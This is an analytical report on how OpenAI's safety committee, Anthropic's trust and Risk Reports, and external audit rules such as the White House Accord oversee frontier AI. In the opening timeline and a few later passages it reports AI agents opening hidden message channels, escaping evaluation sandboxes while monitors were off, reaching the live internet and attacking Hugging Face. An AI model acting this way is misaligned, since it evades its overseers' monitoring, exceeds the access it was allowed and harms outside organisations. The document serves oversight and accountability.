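- 12 May 2026: agents began to exchange messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. A team noticed some of this traffic during May, but did not understand its significance.
- 27 June: OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
- 4 July: the agents' activity crashed an internal server. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board.
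- 7 July: staff resumed the cyber evaluations. The agents found another way to communicate within days of losing the first.
- The weekend of 11 July: agents attacked Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack.

Staff therefore had about two months of partial warnings and at least two clear occasions to reconsider. They could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, and before 7 July they could have kept it closed until they understood why the server had crashed. Both decisions were relevant to safety, and the second was to restart after an incident.

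OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee knew of the earlier sandbox failures or took part in the decisions. If the committee knew, its members should explain why they let the tests continue. If it did not, the reporting system failed in much the way Blue Bell's did. Outsiders have no minutes to check, unlike the shareholder who sued Blue Bell.

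Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. Some of that confidence comes from hindsight, since the people who saw the messages in May did not know what would follow. It would also be unreasonable to expect part-time directors to recognise a pattern that full-time engineers had missed. But the directors could have asked for a list of tests that ran without monitoring. In March 2026 OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems used inside the company, yet its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The list would have shown a committee this gap, even if its members knew nothing about message boards.

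OpenAI later measured the effect of the gap by replaying the recorded activity with an expanded monitoring system. Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company built the expanded system after the incident, so the replay probably overstates its performance. Even so, a margin of 30 hours suggests that ordinary monitoring would have given staff a good chance to intervene.

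After the attack, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. The company and outside researchers each published a technical report, but none of this established what the committee had known beforehand. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. A spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The reply has some merit, because models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but neither company had promised two states that a mission-bound committee would oversee its safety practices.

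### The pauses that followed

OpenAI slowed down several times after the attack. It paused reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, after tests indicated that a new model, Astra, might have advanced hacking abilities, the company restricted work on it. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, but the allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the fall. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reasonably concludes that restrictions on one model may move research elsewhere without slowing it overall. A committee that approves decisions model by model could miss such a shift.

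Astra also exposed a weakness in the standards available to the committee. OpenAI had missed the promised annual update to its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, and the framework contained no safeguards for models at the highest, "critical" level of danger. In September, OpenAI placed Astra at that level for hacking but nevertheless prepared to release it. Not For Private Gain describes the company's safeguards for Astra as improvised. If the SSC approved them, its members could use the mission as a guide but had no written standard for a model at that level.

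Later in September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. This time the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later, Business Today reported. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model.

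The mission-only rule is meant for decisions like these, which put safety ahead of income. They would be strong evidence for OpenAI's structure if the SSC had ordered them, or if managers had acted because they expected it to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that models now need a safety review before internal use and another before release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC, which leaves unclear whether the committee must see any particular decision. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what part, if any, the committee played in the September pause or in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Managers may have made both decisions themselves, for instance because they feared another attack, a lawsuit or new laws.

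### Overlapping boards, business ties and missing staff

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain went through the agreements term by term and judged how far OpenAI had complied.

| Term | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule | Potentially noncompliant | The certificate contains the rule, but the year's incidents cast doubt on how OpenAI applies it |
| SSC's approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
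| Power to halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Chair's observer rights | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair and presumably has the rights |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | Potentially noncompliant | There is no public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Second nonprofit-only director | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet named one, with the deadline in late October |
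| Annual public report | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet published one |
| Annual training | Presumed compliant | There is no public confirmation that it took place |

The coalition opposes the restructuring, but it gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt where it had no information. It gave an unqualified "compliant" to only one term in the table, the power to halt releases, because that was the only term for which it had testimony about what the committee had done.

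The oldest complaint is that the two boards overlap. At the time of this assessment, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The same people therefore approve a budget that relies on next quarter's sales and then have to disregard those sales when they discuss whether a model is ready. In principle, the overlap should not affect safety decisions, because the mission-only rule binds directors on either board. Annual training may remind them of the rule, but it cannot show whether they follow it.

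By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors also had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's products. OpenAI announced their appointments on 21 July, the same day it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

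D'Angelo's ties matter most for this view, because OpenAI named him to the SSC in 2024. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major customer of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, adds that he, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes in the chip maker Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The critics do not show that any of these interests changed a vote. A customer may want a supplier to be cautious, since an unsafe model could harm the customer's business. But a committee meant to keep money out of safety decisions would be easier to trust if its members had no money at stake. Under the California memorandum, the PBC's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests compromise his independence.

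The shortage of staff is probably a more serious weakness than the overlap. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. When Taylor was asked at the *Musk v. Altman* trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. That may read too much into one answer, because the question was about research. The committee does not need to do research, but it needs someone who does not work for management and can check management's account of a test.

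For now, the committee relies on briefings from executives and on regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. Those teams have been unstable. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack, and *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the company dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team. The nonprofit's board could fix part of this problem, because the memorandum gives it the final say on what resources it reasonably needs. If the SSC has no staff of its own, the nonprofit's board has either not asked for any or not said publicly that it has.

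OpenAI has replied by listing what it has done since July. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In November it also let in outside assessors, who are named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These steps may well make the models safer, but they mostly strengthen management and outside checks and do little about the committee's dependence on what management tells it.

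### Paul Christiano joins the committee

OpenAI strengthened the SSC on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would attend the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In his role as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

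Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that AI systems might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that people permanently lose control of the results. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thought neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well, including by slowing development where necessary. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

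The appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suspects a public relations move during an uproar over safety, and points out that nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. The timing looks convenient, but the motive matters less than what Christiano can do. He can see what is missing from a technical report, and he has publicly taken the position that present safeguards are not good enough. He also has more influence on the SSC than as one of eleven directors. If the members named in 2024 all remain, two of the five now serve only the nonprofit. The other three could still outvote them if the committee decides by majority, but OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules.

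Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC does not yet meet that standard, since outsiders know of its decisions mainly from a few minutes of testimony. The PBC's annual report is an obvious place to disclose more. Not For Private Gain has asked that the report cover what staff the committee has, when it delayed or stopped a model, and what managers told it about the failures before the Hugging Face attack. The restructuring's first anniversary was in late October 2026, and no report appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum sets no exact date for the report, and OpenAI could meet its terms without mentioning the committee.

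## The view that an independent trust should choose the directors: Anthropic

OpenAI's mission-only rule limits what directors may consider, but most members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the board of the business. Anthropic's founders focused on who picks the directors, and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. The idea is that directors will find it easier to put safety ahead of sales if investors and executives cannot remove them. Management must also report to the board and the trust every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models.

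### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), like OpenAI's business. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why Anthropic thought this status was not enough. It lets directors consider the public interest, but does not make them directly accountable to the public or give them any particular incentive to serve it. Suppose the directors release a model too early and criminals use it to attack a hospital. The patients cannot vote on whether to re-elect the directors, but the shareholders can, and they may have made money from the release. The trust gives the vote on most board seats to people who do not profit from the model.

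The trust is designed to have five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who is known for his work in global health. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), trustees serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees regularly reconsider whether they should stay. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee, but management cannot veto their choice. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and the company and some of its larger, longer-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement.

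Anthropic also wanted to avoid a crisis like the one at OpenAI in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend assuring investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had filled all its seats on the board. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, thought a similar episode was possible. She was probably right, because the trust can replace most of the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive.

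### Seven seats and five classes of shares

The trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors in late 2023. According to a forum comment by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority of the board.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, on 1 June (Anthropic (2026) announced this the same day). The public version followed on 26 October. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes its five classes of shares:

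| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no other vote |

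The trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share decides who fills the other three seats and whether shareholder proposals pass. Each founder who remains at the company has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven founders can control the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more shares to the public does not dilute the founders' vote. Classes E, F and T carry no right to profits.

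Anthropic favours the founders because it considers them unusually well suited to look after its mission, according to a Reuters report on the filing in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their vote also makes a hostile takeover harder, because investors who wanted to buy the company and drop its safety commitments would need the founders' agreement. But each founder owns more than 240 million Class A shares, according to the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with around $4 billion. So the trust keeps personal financial interests out of the choice of four directors, but the founders choose the other three.

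Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised more than $107 billion, including from a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic had amended its registration statement on 2 November but kept the main terms, which gave the founders 50.1% and the trust a majority of seats.

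The listing did not give public investors control, but Anthropic still has to earn money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had taken in $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It can therefore afford to delay one model, but even a director with no shares would know that several long delays would be harder to afford.

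### After the founders leave

According to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. If shareholders vote on one group each year, an investor who won every contested seat would still need two annual elections to gain a majority. Most large American companies have moved to electing all their directors every year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Staggered terms protect directors whether they are resisting pressure to release a model early or have stopped paying attention.

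The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The company has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway in how it measures this, so the purpose alone would do little to restrain a determined new owner.

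### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Anthropic has limited the trust's power from the beginning. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explained in 2023 that the trust's designers had included ways to change it because it was so novel. One allows a supermajority of stockholders to amend the trust and its powers. The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. An academic paper covered by Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's, but notes that investors can terminate the arrangement.

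The classes of shares created for the listing affect who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can do so. Employees' Class E shares let them vote on limited matters, which may include overruling the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees reversed the board's decision by threatening to resign. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance of leaders and staff at Anthropic could overrule the trustees by voting, without threatening to resign.

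There is a reasonable case for an override, because five trustees who answer mainly to one another could make a terrible mistake, such as filling the board with people who do not understand the company. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the people who could use the override include the managers whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. Even if they never use it, trustees who know it exists might avoid a confrontation they expect to lose, and outsiders would see only a trust that agrees with management.

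### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan has useful experience because he runs a company that has to test its products and satisfy regulators before it can sell them. But neither man made his career in AI research, unlike Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano on OpenAI's committee. TheWrap reported in 2023 that Christiano was then one of the LTBT's trustees.

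Two directors cannot outvote the other five, so the committee's influence depends on its charter, especially on whether it can delay a release itself or only advise the board to do so. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, assigns the committee no task and sets no schedule for its meetings. Management sends its risk reports to the full board instead. Anthropic could also make this the committee that oversees auditors under the White House Accord, if it gives members enough time and staff.

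Executives keep a strong position elsewhere on the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chairs the board and sits on its nominations and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect a majority of the directors. The trust was meant to make the board independent, but its power to elect directors has also allowed an executive to help select candidates. The harm is limited as long as the trustees make their own choices for their four seats.

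### How a Risk Report reaches the board and the trust

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a scheduled review of safety decisions than anything in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets out the following cycle:

1. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the company's models and activities as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model available to the public on that date. It also covers internal models that could pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by sabotaging the company's work or by automating research. Any model that carries out research on a large scale without human help counts.

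2. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.

3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make the final decision on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it.

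4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT.

5. Anthropic publishes a version of the report that discloses where it has removed sensitive information. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, so they can object if the public version is misleading.

For each danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, the report gives the evidence from tests, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Management must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also say where its practice has departed from the last report and where it has missed its published goals for improving safety.

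The most unusual requirement applies when Anthropic has begun to use a risky new model internally since the last report. Management must explain how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information. A court applying the business judgment rule would not ask the second question. But the chief executive and the RSO approve management's answers, and the RSO's duties include approving such decisions to begin with, so they are partly judging themselves.

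Anthropic's first Risk Report dates from February 2026, when the company introduced the cycle, so the second was due between May and August. If staff had begun using a far more dangerous model in March, the routine cycle might not have required management to re-examine that decision until August, five months later. The present policy reduces this gap by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. It also requires one when the company releases a significantly more capable model to the public. But for internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff first use the model, so a slow assessment could postpone the deadline.

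In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to as much as six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

### When others must approve a report or examine it

The board and the LTBT must explicitly approve a Risk Report only when what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might accept that its new model could help a criminal make a weapon, but argue that it adds little to the danger because the criminal could use models that several other companies already sell.

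A second opinion is sensible here, because every developer in a race can make the same argument and the risks from all of them add up. The phrase "major role" is the weak point. The policy does not name anyone to judge whether the argument played one, so that judgement presumably falls first to the chief executive and the RSO. If they conclude that the model is safe enough regardless of what competitors do, they can proceed without the approval of the board or the trust.

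An outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to the extent set out in the policy, and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The LTBT can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, a power it gained on 29 April 2026, two weeks after its appointees became a majority of the board. The LTBT must approve the choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

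Outside reviewers receive an almost complete copy within a week of the board and the trust receiving theirs, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO will normally have made their decision. The reviewers can still expose a bad decision and may make managers more careful about the next one.

The board has other sources of information between reports. Every quarter it receives an update on employees' complaints that the company may have broken the policy. Management must tell it promptly if an investigation confirms a complaint that involves a serious safety risk. If a complaint is about the RSO, employees must be able to take it to a member of the board. This is an improvement on a system in which everything passes through management, although it depends on employees noticing a problem and being willing to report it. About once a year,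 an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, effective 24 February, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

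Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

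In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision open. The first situation looks unlikely while Anthropic and OpenAI are so closely matched. Identifying the second requires detailed knowledge of competitors' safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for dangers that competitors would create anyway. If criminals can get the same help from another company's model, a pause by Anthropic alone may protect few people. The reasoning is much weaker for Anthropic's own accidents. Its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and a competitor's lower standards would not have made those break-ins less harmful. Stopping such tests removes a danger that Anthropic created.

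The change also provides limited evidence about the trust. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Version 3.0 took effect seven weeks before Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees formed a majority of the board, so the decision does not show how a board with that majority would vote. But Anthropic has published three further versions since the announcement, and none of them restores the old commitment. Either the trust's directors accept the company's argument, or they have not been willing to insist on restoring the commitment.

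### Choosing directors and reviewing decisions

Suppose the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report and let hundreds of employees use a new model. The trustees read the report and think the tests were too weak. Unless the decision relied heavily on marginal risk analysis, they have no power to stop it. They can request an outside review, which would take about a month, and urge the directors to intervene. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace four of them, but the new directors would need time to understand the model before they could sensibly overrule management. The power to choose directors is therefore better suited to a disagreement that lasts for months than to a decision the company must make within a week.

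Directors elected by the trust may still disagree with it. They do not take orders from the trustees and, unlike OpenAI's directors, can decide that a delay would cost shareholders too much. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the registration statement plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

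He also thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. This matters because the trustees' influence depends mainly on recognising good candidates. They could choose honest, experienced directors who run a large company well but cannot tell which test a technical report is missing. Outside reviewers could supply some of that knowledge. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a Risk Report, and that it may later require this. Directors without a technical background would then have an expert's criticism when they first read management's case.

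## The view that law should require review and outsiders should check it

Anthropic wrote the rule that lets its trustees request an outside review, and its board can amend that rule. OpenAI promised to update its Preparedness Framework every year and then missed an update. To people who want a legal requirement, both companies show that a developer that sets its own rules for reviewing safety can change or neglect them when a review becomes burdensome. They want the law to specify whether, when and how reviews take place, and they want people outside the company to check the results.

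### What a company can avoid by writing its own rules

Suppose a developer's framework requires a board review of any "major deployment", and managers want to let 500 automated agents edit the company's code using an unreleased model. If the managers decide that internal use is not deployment, the directors never review the plan. If they decide that it is, they might still schedule the review for a month after the agents start work, or pick a reviewer and share only the tests that the model passed. None of this would break the framework's rules. A statute could require review of internal use, set a deadline and give the reviewer a right to the full record.

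Competition is another reason to prefer a law. OpenAI said its pause in September 2026 put it at a real disadvantage, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unconditional commitment to pause. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on every developer it covers, so a careful company that complied would fall less far behind its competitors. A law would not remove the problem entirely, because a state or country cannot easily regulate developers abroad.

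Outsiders also find it hard to check a voluntary promise. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates agreements with companies when a foreign investment might threaten national security. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. A board's private resolution to review safety twice a year would fail this test even if the directors kept to it, because outsiders could not see whether the directors had met and could do nothing if they had not.

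### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other companies divide the management of risk among three groups, known as lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI developer could do the same:

- The first line is the people who build and sell the product. They also manage its risks. A research lead would answer for the risks of her own project, and a senior executive such as the chief technology officer would answer for all of them.
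- The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance. They help the builders, but also monitor and challenge them. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the process.
- The third line is internal audit. Its staff work for the company but independently of its managers. They examine the work of the builders and the risk specialists, and report any shortcomings directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

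Suppose a developer wants its employees to start using a new model. The research lead tests the model and limits who can use it. A risk specialist asks why nobody tested whether it could steal passwords. Weeks later, an internal auditor checks whether the limits on access work and whether anyone answered the specialist's question. If nobody did, the auditor tells the board, without needing the chief executive's permission.

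Schuett argues that directors need "an independent ally in the company" because they work part-time and depend on executives for information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to lack one. An auditor in that role might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before agents attacked Hugging Face.

External auditors can also inform the board, but Schuett thinks they should supplement internal audit rather than replace it. They may not understand the company well enough, managers may be reluctant to show them sensitive research, and most of their audits describe the company at a single moment. When he wrote, research laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to have no internal audit team. Large technology companies had internal audit teams, but these paid little attention to the harm that AI might do to society. He advised the technology companies to assign some of their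 existing auditors to AI, and the laboratories to appoint at least one person to do internal audit.

The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett nevertheless found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the survey was small and measured impressions, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

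Critics of the model point to failures at banks. People who earned money by taking risks had little reason to limit those risks, and the specialists who were supposed to challenge them were sometimes too close to them or knew too little. The specialists might not realise that they saw only what the risk-takers chose to show them. When there are several layers of checking, each group can also assume that another has dealt with a problem. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but thinks they concern how companies apply the model. He may be right, but this defence is hard to disprove because one can always blame a failure on poor application.

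### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 contains a similar division of work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
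2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The internal team in the accord does work that Schuett would divide between risk specialists and internal auditors. The division matters because risk specialists often help to design the controls, and if they later check those controls, they have to admit their own mistakes. But under the accord, the board committee receives several accounts of the same controls, so a director who reads both the managers' report and the external auditor's could notice something the managers left out.

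The former CFIUS official mainly complains that the accord doesn't legally compel the companies to change their behaviour or, more importantly, alter their commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. The official also criticises the wording, in which the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from an agreement because they make it impossible to show that a company has broken it. The companies wrote "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Mascellino reads the accord more generously, reporting that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not lawmakers later adopt them. The difference between these readings hardly matters in court, and the accord sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. President Trump called the accord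 morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves.

The accord also leaves the quality of the checks to each company. The National Law Review points out that it does not define who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and does not require anyone to publish the results. It also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A developer could therefore hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards, ask it to examine one of them, receive a favourable report and truthfully claim to have followed the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives a similar example and calls for rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and would probably gain from these rules, but the accord does leave the gap she describes.

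The companies' regular meetings could fill some of these gaps, but they also carry legal risk. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits alleging that developers coordinated to slow down AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company that wants to avoid common standards could cite these suits as a reason.

OpenAI has taken the clearest step of any signatory since September by deciding to let in outside assessors. The company said this supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already set up board committees that could receive the auditors' reports, so for these two companies the fourth layer may need little more than a change to a committee's charter.

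### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

Several American states have gone further than the accord by passing laws. According to Crowell & Moring, these laws require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. The European Union's AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models. To help show that they comply, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security.

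The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create national rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with other members on 23 July 2026. The table compares the bill with the accord and the three state laws.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it asks of developers | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Four layers of controls and checks, including a board committee | Yes, but with no set interval or standard |
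| California's SB 53 | State law | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks; report to the state on risks from internal use | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Undergo independent safety audits | Every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Publish information on models; manage severe risks; report incidents | Yes, by independent verification organisations |

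Illinois comes closest to what supporters of this view want, because its audits are annual, whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the first ones are more than a year away, and a developer can train, release and replace a model between audits. In October 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could address part of Desai's complaint about the accord.

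The FRONTIER Act would regulate developers according to their size and what their models can do. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to the sponsors' summary cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the idea of compulsory outside reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer has commercial as well as safety reasons to like a national law, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several.

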